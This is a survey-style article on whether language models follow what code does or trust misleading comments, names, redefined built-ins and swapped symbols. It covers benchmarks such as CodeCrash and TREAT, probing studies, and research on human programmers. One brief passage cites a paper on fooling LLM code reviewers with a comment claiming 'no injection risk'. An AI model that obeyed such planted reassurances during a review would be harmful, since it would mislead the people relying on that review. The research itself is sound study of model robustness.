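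QwQ calculated −1 twice before it turned to the comment. It repeated the calculation several more times with the same result, then began searching for combinations that add up to 12. The list contains 3, 4 and 5, which do, so it tried to justify counting those numbers. Eventually it wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the run ended.

Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. It occurred in less than 1% of these tasks, but it may account for most of the harm that hints did to QwQ on LiveCodeBench, where the model's total fell by only five questions. Reasoning collapse also differs from gullibility. QwQ kept trying to reconcile the comment with the code, whereas a model that believed the comment would have answered 12 and one that dismissed it would have answered −1.

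As the researchers added false comments to more of the eligible places, from none to all, accuracy on CRUXEval fell fairly steadily for the Qwen models they tested, and fastest for the smaller ones. QwQ's answers grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens. Answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote out ordinary steps, shrank from 295 to 275 tokens, so it apparently did no extra work on the contradictions.

### Results for newer models

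In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of change on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used different programs, from the coding websites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, and hid the function names. These figures are relative falls, in percent, for the seven models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Baseline score | False comments | False messages | False hints |
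|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −13.6 | −1.5 | −6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −2.5 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −27.6 | −10.8 | −8.4 |

False wording had essentially no effect on GPT-5. The published scores are consistent with a test of 208 questions. If that is the correct size, GPT-5's 0.5% loss is one question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most four.

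The results for the other models show that reasoning alone is not enough. Qwen3-235B lost more than a quarter of its score to generic false comments, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost 5%. Hints had barely affected DeepSeek-R1 in CodeCrash, but it lost about 6% here. A model that resists misleading text in one set of programs may not resist it in another.

All of these models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Given GPT-5's result, comments this crude probably wouldn't mislead the strongest current models on short functions. The result is weaker evidence about long programs, where a model can't check every claim, or about a well-written comment that is wrong in one detail.

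Nine other models in TREAT answered directly, and their relative falls, averaged over all the changes, ranged from 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 31% for Qwen2.5-72B. Across all 16 models, the average fall from false comments was 16.0% according to the paper's results table, but 20.0% according to its text.

### Telling models to ignore comments

If a model followed false comments because the user seemed to want that, telling it to ignore them should help. Lam and colleagues tested three models on LiveCodeBench with an added instruction to ignore comments and other non-code text. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

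| Model | How it answered | No false words | False comments | False comments, told to ignore | False hints | False hints, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Directly | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | With steps | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | Directly | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | With steps | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
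| Qwen2.5-72B | Directly | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | With steps | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered directly. When they wrote out their steps, it recovered about half of DeepSeek V3's loss from false comments and a smaller share of the other two models' losses.

This suggests that the models answering directly could not disregard the comments, even when instructed to. The false comments were still part of the input, and the models had no intermediate steps in which to discount them. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that warning models about false names improved their summaries but did not fully undo the damage.

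For output prediction, deleting the comments before the model sees the program is a much more reliable remedy. Ordinary software can do this exactly, and CodeCrash did it to produce its baseline. Printed messages are harder to remove because they are part of what the program does.

### When false comments did no harm

CodeCrash also tested the reverse task, input prediction, on the CRUXEval functions. The model sees a program and an output, and has to find an input that produces it. When models answered directly, false comments raised average scores by 2.2 points, and false messages left them almost unchanged. False hints, which now named a wrong input, lowered scores by 12.6 points when models answered directly and by 7.9 points when they wrote out their steps.

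The models may have believed the false comments that improved their results. Many inputs can give the same output, and the easiest to find are often those that make the program do very little. A comment saying that the code has no effect points toward those inputs.

In one case, relying on false comments led GPT-4o to the right answer. The function applies a list of rules to a text, such as reversing it or turning it into capitals, and the required output was "HI~". Without comments, the model chose rules that capitalised the text and then reversed it, which gives "~IH". With false comments, it noted that most operations supposedly didn't affect the result, looked for an input that would trigger none of them, and found one that worked.

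### Trust in comments or deference to an answer?

A model that answers 3 because of the comment "The return value is 3" may be trusting the comment as a description of the code, or it may be deferring to a suggested answer, as it might if the user had written "I think it's 3". Two findings from CodeCrash point toward deference, at least in some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted generic false comments fairly well but not comments that stated a value. On LiveCodeBench, extra reasoning protected o3-mini from the generic comments but not from the ones that stated a value.

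A true comment doesn't always correct a model's misreading of code. Gemma 3 27B mostly kept misreading `randomNum(max, min)` even when a true comment explained the parameters. Karvonen and colleagues also asked it to look for bugs in that function, which cut the share of wrong answers from 87% to 43%, so the wording of a question can evidently matter more than a comment.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave models incorrect instructions for repairing faulty code. The models overwhelmingly recognised the instructions as wrong when asked to assess them, yet made more errors under the same instructions when asked to write the repair. Models have more reason to obey an instruction than a comment, so the result doesn't apply directly to comments. But it does mean that a model's wrong answer is poor evidence of what it would say if asked whether the comment was true.

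Other experiments suggest that models don't simply do what comments say. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), weaker models received comments from a stronger source while they wrote programs. Comments with correct content raised their pass@1 by 17.2% on average. Comments that described a wrong solution left it unchanged, while comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested more realistic false comments, which were generated from the faulty code itself. Bug-fixing models did the same or slightly worse with them.

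An experiment to separate trust from deference could vary both where the false words appear and what they claim. For `largest_price` and the input [3, 5, 2], all four of these cues point to the wrong answer 3:

| Source of the words | False description | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | "Keeps the first price" | "Returns 3" |
| Message from the user | "I think it keeps the first price" | "I think it returns 3" |

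A directional test would score each cue against a version with no cue. If models trust comments specifically, the top row should have the higher scores, and the description should work nearly as well as the finished answer. If models defer to suggested answers, the right-hand column should have high scores, whoever supplies them. Another version with an irrelevant number, such as "See ticket 3", would catch models that just copy a nearby figure. Researchers could make the same comparison without code, since *Unspoken Hints* already plants hints in mathematics and logic problems.

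Such an experiment should include docstrings, because they describe a whole function and often contain examples of correct outputs. CodeCrash put its false wording only in ordinary comments and printed messages. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) had models predict a function's outputs from its first line and docstring, without seeing the body. The models got every output in a test right 5.6 to 19.0 percentage points more often with docstrings written to capture the full behaviour than with docstrings by people or by other models. A false docstring with that much detail would imply a specific wrong output for almost any input, which is what a directional test needs.

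A comment can both describe code and suggest what a reviewer should conclude about it. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) gives the example of a comment containing the phrase "no injection risk" in code under security review.

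## Do models follow the code when it redefines a familiar name or rule?

False comments and borrowed names leave a program's behaviour unchanged. A programmer can also change what a familiar word does. Python, for example, lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, the ready-made functions that come with the language. This program swaps two of them in its first line:

```python
min, max = max, min

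def price_range(prices):
    return max(prices) - min(prices)
```

Python evaluates the right-hand side before assigning, so `min` now refers to the function that finds the largest item, and `max` to the one that finds the smallest. For [3, 5, 2], `max(prices)` gives 2 and `min(prices)` gives 5, so `price_range` returns −3. Someone who assumes the two names have their usual meanings will expect 3.

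The first line changes what two names refer to, and the lines below keep using those names, so the result changes, which would not happen with a consistent renaming. The change is explicit in the code, and a reader only has to apply it.

Swaps this blunt are rare, but milder redefinitions are more common. For example, many languages let programmers redefine operators such as `+` for their own data types.

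### The identifier-swap experiment of 2023

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models account for a swap of two built-in functions when they continue a program. They collected 1,000 functions from public Python projects that each had a docstring and used at least two built-in functions. Above each function, they added a line that swapped two of the built-ins it used.

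The model saw the line that swaps the two names, the start of the function and the docstring. The researchers then tested which of two bodies it preferred: the original, which the swap had made wrong, or a version with the two names exchanged, which was now correct. In their example, the first line swaps `len`, which counts items, and `print`, which displays text, and the docstring describes a function that prints the length of x. The correct code is now `len(print(x))`, but models preferred `print(len(x))`.

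The researchers calculated the probability each model gave to each body as a continuation and counted the more probable one as the model's choice, so the models didn't write anything themselves. The test covered OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex families, Meta's OPT, Salesforce's CodeGen and Google's FLAN-T5, all from 2022 or earlier. Every model gave the wrong body a higher probability every time.

Accuracy was already zero, so larger models couldn't make more mistakes, but in the OPT and GPT-3 families they preferred the wrong body more strongly. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. But results for CodeGen were mostly flat, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller one.

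Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models from Anthropic chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the models clearly favored the version that fits the usual meanings.

But a model might also prefer the original body because of memorisation. That body came from a public GitHub project with at least 100 stars, so it may well have been in the training data, whereas the corrected body was almost certainly new. Memorisation could also explain part of the inverse scaling. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) cites several findings that memorisation increases with model size.

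Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem. Later tests have mostly redefined ordinary words or operators instead of Python's built-ins, so they are only indirect evidence of how newer models would do on the original task.

### Redefined words and larger models

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse, including one called Redefine. A typical question redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. The task's submitter expected larger models to be more confident in the usual meanings, making those meanings harder to override in them. The smallest model in every family scored above chance, while the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of the families.

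The trend may not continue as models grow. The 2023 survey describes a test of still larger models on the same collection of tasks. On some tasks, performance fell with model size and then recovered. The researchers who ran the test suggested that a large enough model can learn to ignore the tempting wrong task.

Results from November 2026 fit this for the strongest models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three recent models 1,244 Redefine questions. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. Without the definitions, the two OpenAI models used the usual meanings about 98% of the time, so following the new ones meant overriding their default.

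The questions have been public since 2023, so training on them may have raised the high scores. The low score is also less general than it looks. The related DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 97% of new questions about invented business vocabularies when given the definition, and 70% without it. These definitions may be easier to accept because a restaurant group giving a common word a special sense is more plausible than someone setting π to 462.

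### Swapped symbols and new symbols

A model can fail on a redefinition because the old meaning is too familiar or because any new rule is hard to apply. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) help separate these two causes in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models a small C-like language and formal rules for what each symbol does, then asked for the final value of every variable in a program.

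In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, symbols from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaced all the operators and keywords. Both versions require the model to use the supplied rules, but only the swapped symbols conflict with the meanings it learned in training.

The researchers wrote a coarse version of the rules, which describes each operation as a whole, and a fine version, which describes each small step of an operation. This table gives the percentage of programs for which a model got every final value right. The 162 programs were short, and their variable names were random strings.

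| Model | Coarse: usual | Coarse: new symbols | Coarse: swapped | Fine: usual | Fine: new symbols | Fine: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with steps | 78 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with steps | 75 | 56 | 3 | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 82 | 71 | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

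The drop in score from usual to new symbols measures how hard it is to apply unfamiliar rules. The further drop from new to swapped symbols measures the conflict with old meanings. With the coarse rules, Llama 3.3 lost 19 points in the first drop and 53 in the second, while GPT-5-mini lost 5 and then 15. The conflict probably matters even more than these figures suggest, because the swap changed only twelve symbols while the new-symbol version replaced all the operators and keywords.

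Misunderstanding the notation can't explain much of this. In a separate test, most of the models matched the formal rules, including the altered ones, to English descriptions almost perfectly. They could read the new rule for `+` but didn't reliably use it when running a program.

The form of the rules evidently affects whether a model uses a symbol's new meaning instead of its usual one, so a fixed expectation about `+` isn't the whole explanation either. With swapped symbols, QwQ-32B got 71% of the programs right under coarse rules but 7% under fine rules, although the symbols had the same new meanings in both.

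Neither change had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro with short programs, but both lowered its scores on longer ones. On artificial programs with a median of 794 lines, using the coarse rules, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 49% with new ones and 26% with swapped ones. Length is only part of the difficulty, because those programs are also full of deeply nested loops and conditions. Still, the results fit the idea that models fall back on familiar meanings when programs are hard to follow.

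These scores count only right answers, so they can't show how many of the wrong ones followed the usual rules.

### Predicting whether a program will fail

Several members of the same team later studied a task with a much shorter answer. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) argue that models often predict a familiar outcome instead of following the code. For example, if someone redefines the comparison in a standard sorting program, a model may still predict the usual sorted list.

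In their test, PrEx, the model must predict whether a program will run successfully or stop with an error and, if it will stop, which numbered rule it breaks. They started with 491 valid programs in the same C-like language and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, an undeclared variable, and a `break` or `continue` outside a loop. Random guessing scores about 17%.

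The table shows the three models with the best results on short programs, using the coarse rules. The long programs are the artificial ones.

| Model | Programs | Usual | New symbols | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Short | 99 | 98 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Long | 89 | 68 | 58 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | Short | 99 | 91 | 79 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | Long | 88 | 66 | 54 |
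| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | Short | 99 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | Long | 73 | 24 | 48 |

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the scores say little about the strongest systems of 2026.

Across all their models, new symbols did more harm on short programs (a median loss of 32 points) than swapped ones (19 points). Thimmaiah and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the task was different. The new symbols replace the remainder operator, `break` and `continue`, but the swap leaves their meanings unchanged, so a model can spot many of the faults without learning any new rule.

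Swapping `*` and `/` still lowered the best scores on short programs to about 80%. Marinov and colleagues found that models missed more divisions by zero under the swap, and suggest a bias toward standard division. With the swap, 3045 divided by 0 is written `3045 * 0`, so a model that reads `*` as multiplication would miss the error. Wrongly predicting success was a common mistake, which fits this explanation.

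Some errors had little to do with what models learned in training. One model recognised a remainder by zero but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, and PrEx marked the answer wrong. The scores therefore support the conclusion that models "still heavily rely" on patterns from training less firmly than the paper suggests.

### Losing a rule after accepting it

A model can also accept a new meaning and then stop using it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the 2024 model Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

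Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse before the question made "mouse" the more probable answer again. That may be a fair reading in conversation, since the sentence suggests that the speaker has gone back to normal usage. In Python, though, `max` in `price_range` finds the smallest item until another line reassigns it, however often people use `max` normally elsewhere.

Strong expectations and poor tracking are hard to separate completely because both can lead to the same wrong answer. A model that loses track of the new meaning returns to the old one. CTE-Bench has the same ambiguity, since some models' errors matched what the service would have returned before a stated change.

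In a large project, the line that redefines a name may be in another file, and a model that sees only part of the code can't follow it. A similar problem appeared with Wu and Xiao's questions about invented vocabularies. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 15% for words used in their normal sense. Asking again was a poor way to catch errors, since on a larger set of these questions, 41% of the model's initial errors came back unchanged in all ten repeated answers.

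### Inverted rules and the models of late 2026

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested much newer models on two invented languages. Both use unfamiliar symbols for operations such as addition. The second also inverts the control rules, so `if_in` runs the first branch when the condition is false, and `while_in` loops until the condition becomes true. A model had to run two equivalent programs on the same input and get both outputs right.

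| Model | Ordinary control rules | Inverted control rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 99 |
| Opus-5.5 | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 83 | 73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 | 55 |

Each score is a percentage of 100 pairs, so the small losses of the top three models could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's loss of 17 points is less likely to be due to chance.

The models also listed the rules they applied at each step. When the control rules were inverted, agreement with the correct list, averaged over the five models, fell from 97% to 78%, while correct outputs fell only from 89% to 82%. For Qwen3.8-27B, agreement fell from 98% to 70%, although it still got 91% of the pairs right. It may have flipped each condition and then applied the ordinary rules, which would give the right output but the wrong list.

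This is a milder test than a plain swap because the keywords `if_in` and `while_in` look different from `if` and `while`. Every use is therefore a cue that the ordinary rule may not apply. The names `max` and `min` in `price_range` provide no such cue.

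## Why do models rely on names, and do they also represent what the code does?

A false name or comment can change a model's answer for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Training on code with neutral names might weaken a learned habit of relying on names, but it would do little for a model that can't work through a program when it has to answer immediately. It also matters whether a model that answers wrongly failed to work out what the code does or worked it out but didn't use it.

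### Three explanations and what they predict

Models may rely on names because names are good predictors in training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing code, where a function called `total_price` usually does return a total. If this is the cause, the model's wrong answers should match what a false name suggests, even in programs it has never seen, and training on code with neutral names should reduce the effect. Both predictions have some support. Gemma's mistakes about `randomNum` depended on what the parameter names suggested, and the smaller models that Shen and colleagues trained on neutral names handled false names better.

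*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the separate question of how much names reveal. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise eleven ways programs use variables, such as counting or adding up. Average precision, which is high when the top-ranked variables really have the use in question, was 0.14 with only the variable's name and 0.49 with only the nearby code, compared with about 0.05 for random ranking. Variable names are informative, but much less so than a few lines of code. Function names may well reveal more.

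A second explanation is that familiar names trigger memorised answers. If so, renaming should lower accuracy on familiar programs but have little effect on new ones. Models should also sometimes answer a new input with the output for an old one, as Le and colleagues observed with Llama 4 Maverick. Memorisation explains why renaming lowers accuracy better than it explains why models give answers that match a false name, unless that name triggers a memorised answer from another program.

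The remaining explanation is that following the code takes a lot of calculation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation when it answers directly. If models fall back on names for this reason, names should matter more in harder programs and less when the model can write out its steps. CodeCrash fits this only partly, because written steps helped much more against false hints than against false comments. No one seems to have tested whether false names do more harm in harder programs.

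These explanations don't exclude each other, and a single wrong answer may have more than one cause.

### Good names from scrambled code

Decompiled code is an unusual test of memorisation. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and developers often strip out the original names. A decompiler turns the instructions back into readable code, with placeholder names such as `iVar1` and `param_1`. If a language model then suggests sensible names, it may have analysed the code or recognised a well-known function from its structure.

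Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, gave this task to Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Twenty-five of the functions were textbook examples. Asjad wrote another 20 after fixing the plan for the analysis and kept them unpublished, so neither model could have memorised them. Each model saw every function in three versions, which look roughly like this:

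```c
/* decompiled */
for (v1 = 0; p1[v1] != 0; v1 = v1 + 1)
/* consistently renamed */
for (p1 = 0; v1[p1] != 0; p1 = p1 + 1)
/* scrambled */
for (v2 = 0; v1[v1] != 0; p1 = v2 + 1)
```

After consistent renaming, a reader can still follow each variable through the loop. Scrambling keeps the operations and the shape of the loop, but it replaces each occurrence of a variable with a separately chosen placeholder. This destroys the links between uses of the same variable, so the program no longer makes sense.

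If the models chose names by following variables through the code, scrambling should have made the names worse, but Asjad found no detectable difference. Asjad scored the suggested names by how similar they were in meaning to the original ones, compared with a chance level based on the model's own suggestions for other functions. On the new functions, Sonnet 5 beat chance by 0.072 and Gemini by 0.105, while acceptable synonyms would have beaten it by about 0.2. For Sonnet 5, the difference between the decompiled and scrambled versions was −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.030). Asjad made twelve such comparisons across the two models and the two sets of functions, and none showed a clear effect.

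The models guessed names better than chance even for code written after they were trained, which memorised functions can't explain. Asjad suggests that the models may infer names from the operations that survive scrambling, for example by calling a variable `count` because the code adds 1 to something. Both models did better on the textbook functions than on the new ones, as expected if they had memorised some of them, but the tests chosen in advance did not find a significant difference. Asjad also wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis, which could have made their names harder to guess.

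The twelve null results are weaker evidence than they sound, because following variables through the code may have helped quite a lot without being detected. Asjad claims only to rule out contributions above 0.056, which is more than three quarters of Sonnet 5's advantage over chance on the new functions. Even the narrower confidence interval allows a contribution of 0.030, about 40% of that advantage.

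An early version of the experiment used consistent renaming, and a full draft of the paper described this as destroying the links between variables. A later check showed that consistent renaming had preserved all of the links, while scrambling preserved 28%, about the level expected by chance.

### When a direct answer runs out of layers

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much computation models need internally to follow code. The models were given short Python programs with random identifiers and had to answer immediately with a single digit. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from 2024 with 28 layers.

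The researchers examined the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from those numbers at each layer. They also copied the activity into a second run without the program and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, this became possible 10.7 layers after the probe could first predict the answer.

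Harder programs often left the model without a usable answer. The correct answer became usable and survived to the output in 61.1% of programs with one level of function calls, but in 2.5% of those with three. Going from two arithmetic steps to four cut the share from 42.6% to 12.6%, but for a different reason. The answer often became usable in the middle layers, but later layers lost it. When Chen and colleagues put the earlier activity back into a later layer, they recovered the correct answer in about 48% of these cases.

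With ten possible answers and 28 layers, a reading can be right at one layer by luck. The main findings held when the researchers required correct readings at two or three layers in a row, so luck is a less likely explanation. Because the identifiers were random, the result shows that direct answering is hard, but not that models turn to names when it gets too hard.

### Reading a robot's position from a model

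Probes can also test whether a model tracks a program's intermediate states. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language with commands such as `move` and `turnRight` that steer a robot around a grid. In the training text, each program followed five pairs of grids showing the states before and after it ran, but never the states in between.

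The trained model wrote programs for new pairs of grids and got 92.4% of them right. As it wrote, probes predicted the robot's position and direction at that point in the program, and whether an obstacle would block it. The combined accuracy was 63% for the simplest probe and 82% for the most powerful one.

A powerful probe, though, could learn to carry out the commands itself, even if the model stored only a list of them. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, recalculated the robot's path and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If the model stored only a list of commands, the new probes should be as accurate as the original ones. When `turnRight` and `turnLeft` swapped meanings, accuracy fell to 57% for the simplest probe and 81% for the most powerful. When the researchers reassigned all five commands, it fell to 53% and 76%.

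The model's activity therefore fits the real meanings better, which is good evidence that training on text alone can produce some representation of behaviour. The small gap for the most powerful probe suggests that this probe worked out much of the meaning itself instead of extracting it from the model's activity. The programs also had no loops, conditions or names chosen by a programmer, so nothing in them could contradict the commands.

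### Does `result` hold a sum or a maximum?

Vasson and colleagues studied ordinary code, where names and behaviour can conflict. They used variable roles, a classification that Jorma Sajaniemi developed in research on the psychology of programming. A role describes how a variable's value changes as the program runs, whatever the variable is called. In `largest_price`, `result` is a "most-wanted holder" because it keeps the best value so far. If the loop added up the prices, `result` would be a "gatherer".

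Software assigned the roles. In a sample of 660 variables, a human checker agreed with about 86% of the roles it assigned but found it had missed about a third of the roles present.

The researchers tested five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. After the statement that reveals a variable's role, they inserted another mention of the variable, such as `print(result)`, and trained probes on the model's activity at that mention. They used a later mention because these models process text from left to right, so in `result = price` the model reaches the name before the value.

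When given one variable that had a role and another that didn't, the probes scored the first higher about 91% of the time. On a smaller set, replacing the variable's own name with a neutral one lowered the probes' accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. The accuracy of a classifier given only the name fell from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The probes evidently didn't depend much on that one name, although the other names and the comments were unchanged and may have helped.

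Vasson and colleagues then kept the names and changed the operation. For example, they replaced `total += result` with `total = result`, so that `total` held only the latest value. Across 1,698 such pairs, the probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. A classifier based on the visible text reached 75%.

The same probes did badly at yes-or-no classification. With the cutoff fixed in advance, they still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The edits usually moved the score in the right direction, but often not far enough to cross the cutoff. The old name and the unchanged code around it may each have kept the score high. Repeating the edits with neutral names would show how much the name contributed. The cutoff may also suit ordinary pairs of variables better than near-identical ones. Some labels could also be wrong, because language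 models rather than people checked whether each edit changed the role.

### Readable information may not determine the answer

A successful probe extracts information from a model's activity, but the model itself may make little use of that information. Vasson and colleagues also asked models directly whether a variable had a given role. After eight worked examples, Gemma 3 12B was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of the same model's activity did much better, but the comparison is rough because the probes were trained on more than 5,000 labelled pairs.

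Changing a model's internal activity is a stronger test than reading it. The researchers removed patterns linked to particular roles from Gemma 3 12B and had it write programs. The role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but most of those programs were broken, and only 15 passed their tests. Removing random patterns gave similar results. This doesn't prove that the model ignores roles, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of its activity.

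A similar intervention worked much better in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. The study compared a model's activity on programs whose types it predicted correctly with its activity on edited versions that it got wrong, then added the average difference to the model's middle layers on other programs. Without this addition, StarCoderBase-1B, an older and very small model, failed on every test program. With it, the model gave the right answer for 90% of the Python programs with renamed types and 75% of the TypeScript ones. The model had therefore kept its ability to predict the types despite the renaming, and the paper's explanation is that the edits stopped it from recognising its task.

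Abdelsalam and colleagues traced how a false word in a program influences a model's answer. They ran the model on two versions of the program, copied its activity at one token and one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. The influence of a changed word was strongest at the word itself around layer 2, appeared at a few other tokens around layers 10 and 11, and reached the end of the prompt around layers 23 to 26.

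In one example, the false word "odd" replaced "even" and affected the model's middle layers at the `0` in the code's test for even numbers. The word seems to have affected how the model represented the code, not only its final answer. But the researchers found the same sequence when they changed the code instead of the wording, so these results don't show that the model handles words and behaviour through separate routes.

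### Subtracting the misleading part of a name

Gao and colleagues, who turned a model's guess from "sort" into "open" by renaming `arr` to `f`, also proposed a way to prevent such mistakes. The work appeared at a 2023 conference. They distinguish two ways in which names influence an answer. A name can suggest an answer directly, as `f` suggests opening a file, or it can help a model interpret the rest of the code. They treat the direct influence as misleading and the indirect influence as useful. (One sentence in their introduction swaps the two.)

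Their method, CREAM, has the same model score every possible answer three times. $Z_f$ is the score from the code without its names, $Z_t$ the score from the names alone, and $Z_k$ the score from both together. CREAM starts from the total effect of all three inputs (TE) and subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the natural direct effect of the names (NDE):

$$\text{TE} - \alpha \cdot \text{NDE}$$

Both effects measure the change from empty inputs, which give every answer the same score and so don't affect the ranking. What remains is

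$$Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1-\alpha)\,Z_t$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest $Z$. Here is how this could rescue "sort", with invented scores:

| Answer | $Z_f$ | $Z_k$ | $Z_t$ | Total with $\alpha = 0$ | Total with $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.08 |
| open | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.88 |

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on older, smaller models, including CodeBERT. When random names from other programs replaced the originals, CREAM raised CodeBERT's average F1 score for naming functions from 17.9 to 26.1. With the original names, the score hardly changed (40.8 without CREAM and 40.5 with it).

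Subtracting the direct effect accounts for only part of CREAM's improvement. CREAM also trains the model on the separate inputs, and this training alone raised CodeBERT's score on falsely named PHP code from 23.4 to 31.3. The subtraction then raised it to 35.8.

Accurate names often suggest the right answer, so what names suggest on their own isn't always misleading. With random names, larger values of $\alpha$ always helped, but with the original names, performance peaked at around 0.6 and then fell. The best value therefore depends on how often names are false, which a programmer reading unfamiliar code usually doesn't know. CREAM also needs its own training and access to the model's scores, so users of a commercial chatbot can't just turn it on.

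## Do human programmers make the same mistakes?

Programmers reading unfamiliar code also have to decide how far to trust its names. Researchers were studying how people do this decades before language models could read code, and their results help show whether only machines rely on names.

### Beacons

In 1983, Brooks proposed that programmers guess what a program does and then look for features that confirm the guess. He called these features beacons. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) defines a beacon as a typical indicator of a program's function, and names can serve as beacons.

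In one experiment, 45 computer science students and teachers read single lines of code and rated how likely each was to come from a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. They gave the line `mid := (high + low) div 2` higher ratings than `m := (x + y) div 2`, although both do the same calculation. The advanced programmers rated the version with `x` and `y` lower than the intermediate ones did, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers. In an eye-tracking experiment with 19 people, beginners looked fairly evenly at all parts of a program, while experienced programmers concentrated on the informative parts.

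In 1991, Wiedenbeck had novice and advanced programmers study programs with and without a false beacon, then describe what the programs did. The false beacons tended to mislead them, according to the *Extended Online Appendix* of a systematic review of such experiments. Across her studies, advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. According to Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), Pennington found that some less skilled experts guessed a program's function from cues such as variable names without checking the code.

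Good names help people. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code* that programmers located defects faster when names were whole words instead of abbreviations or single letters. The advantage over abbreviations is less certain, since Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues often found no significant difference in comprehension between whole words and abbreviations.

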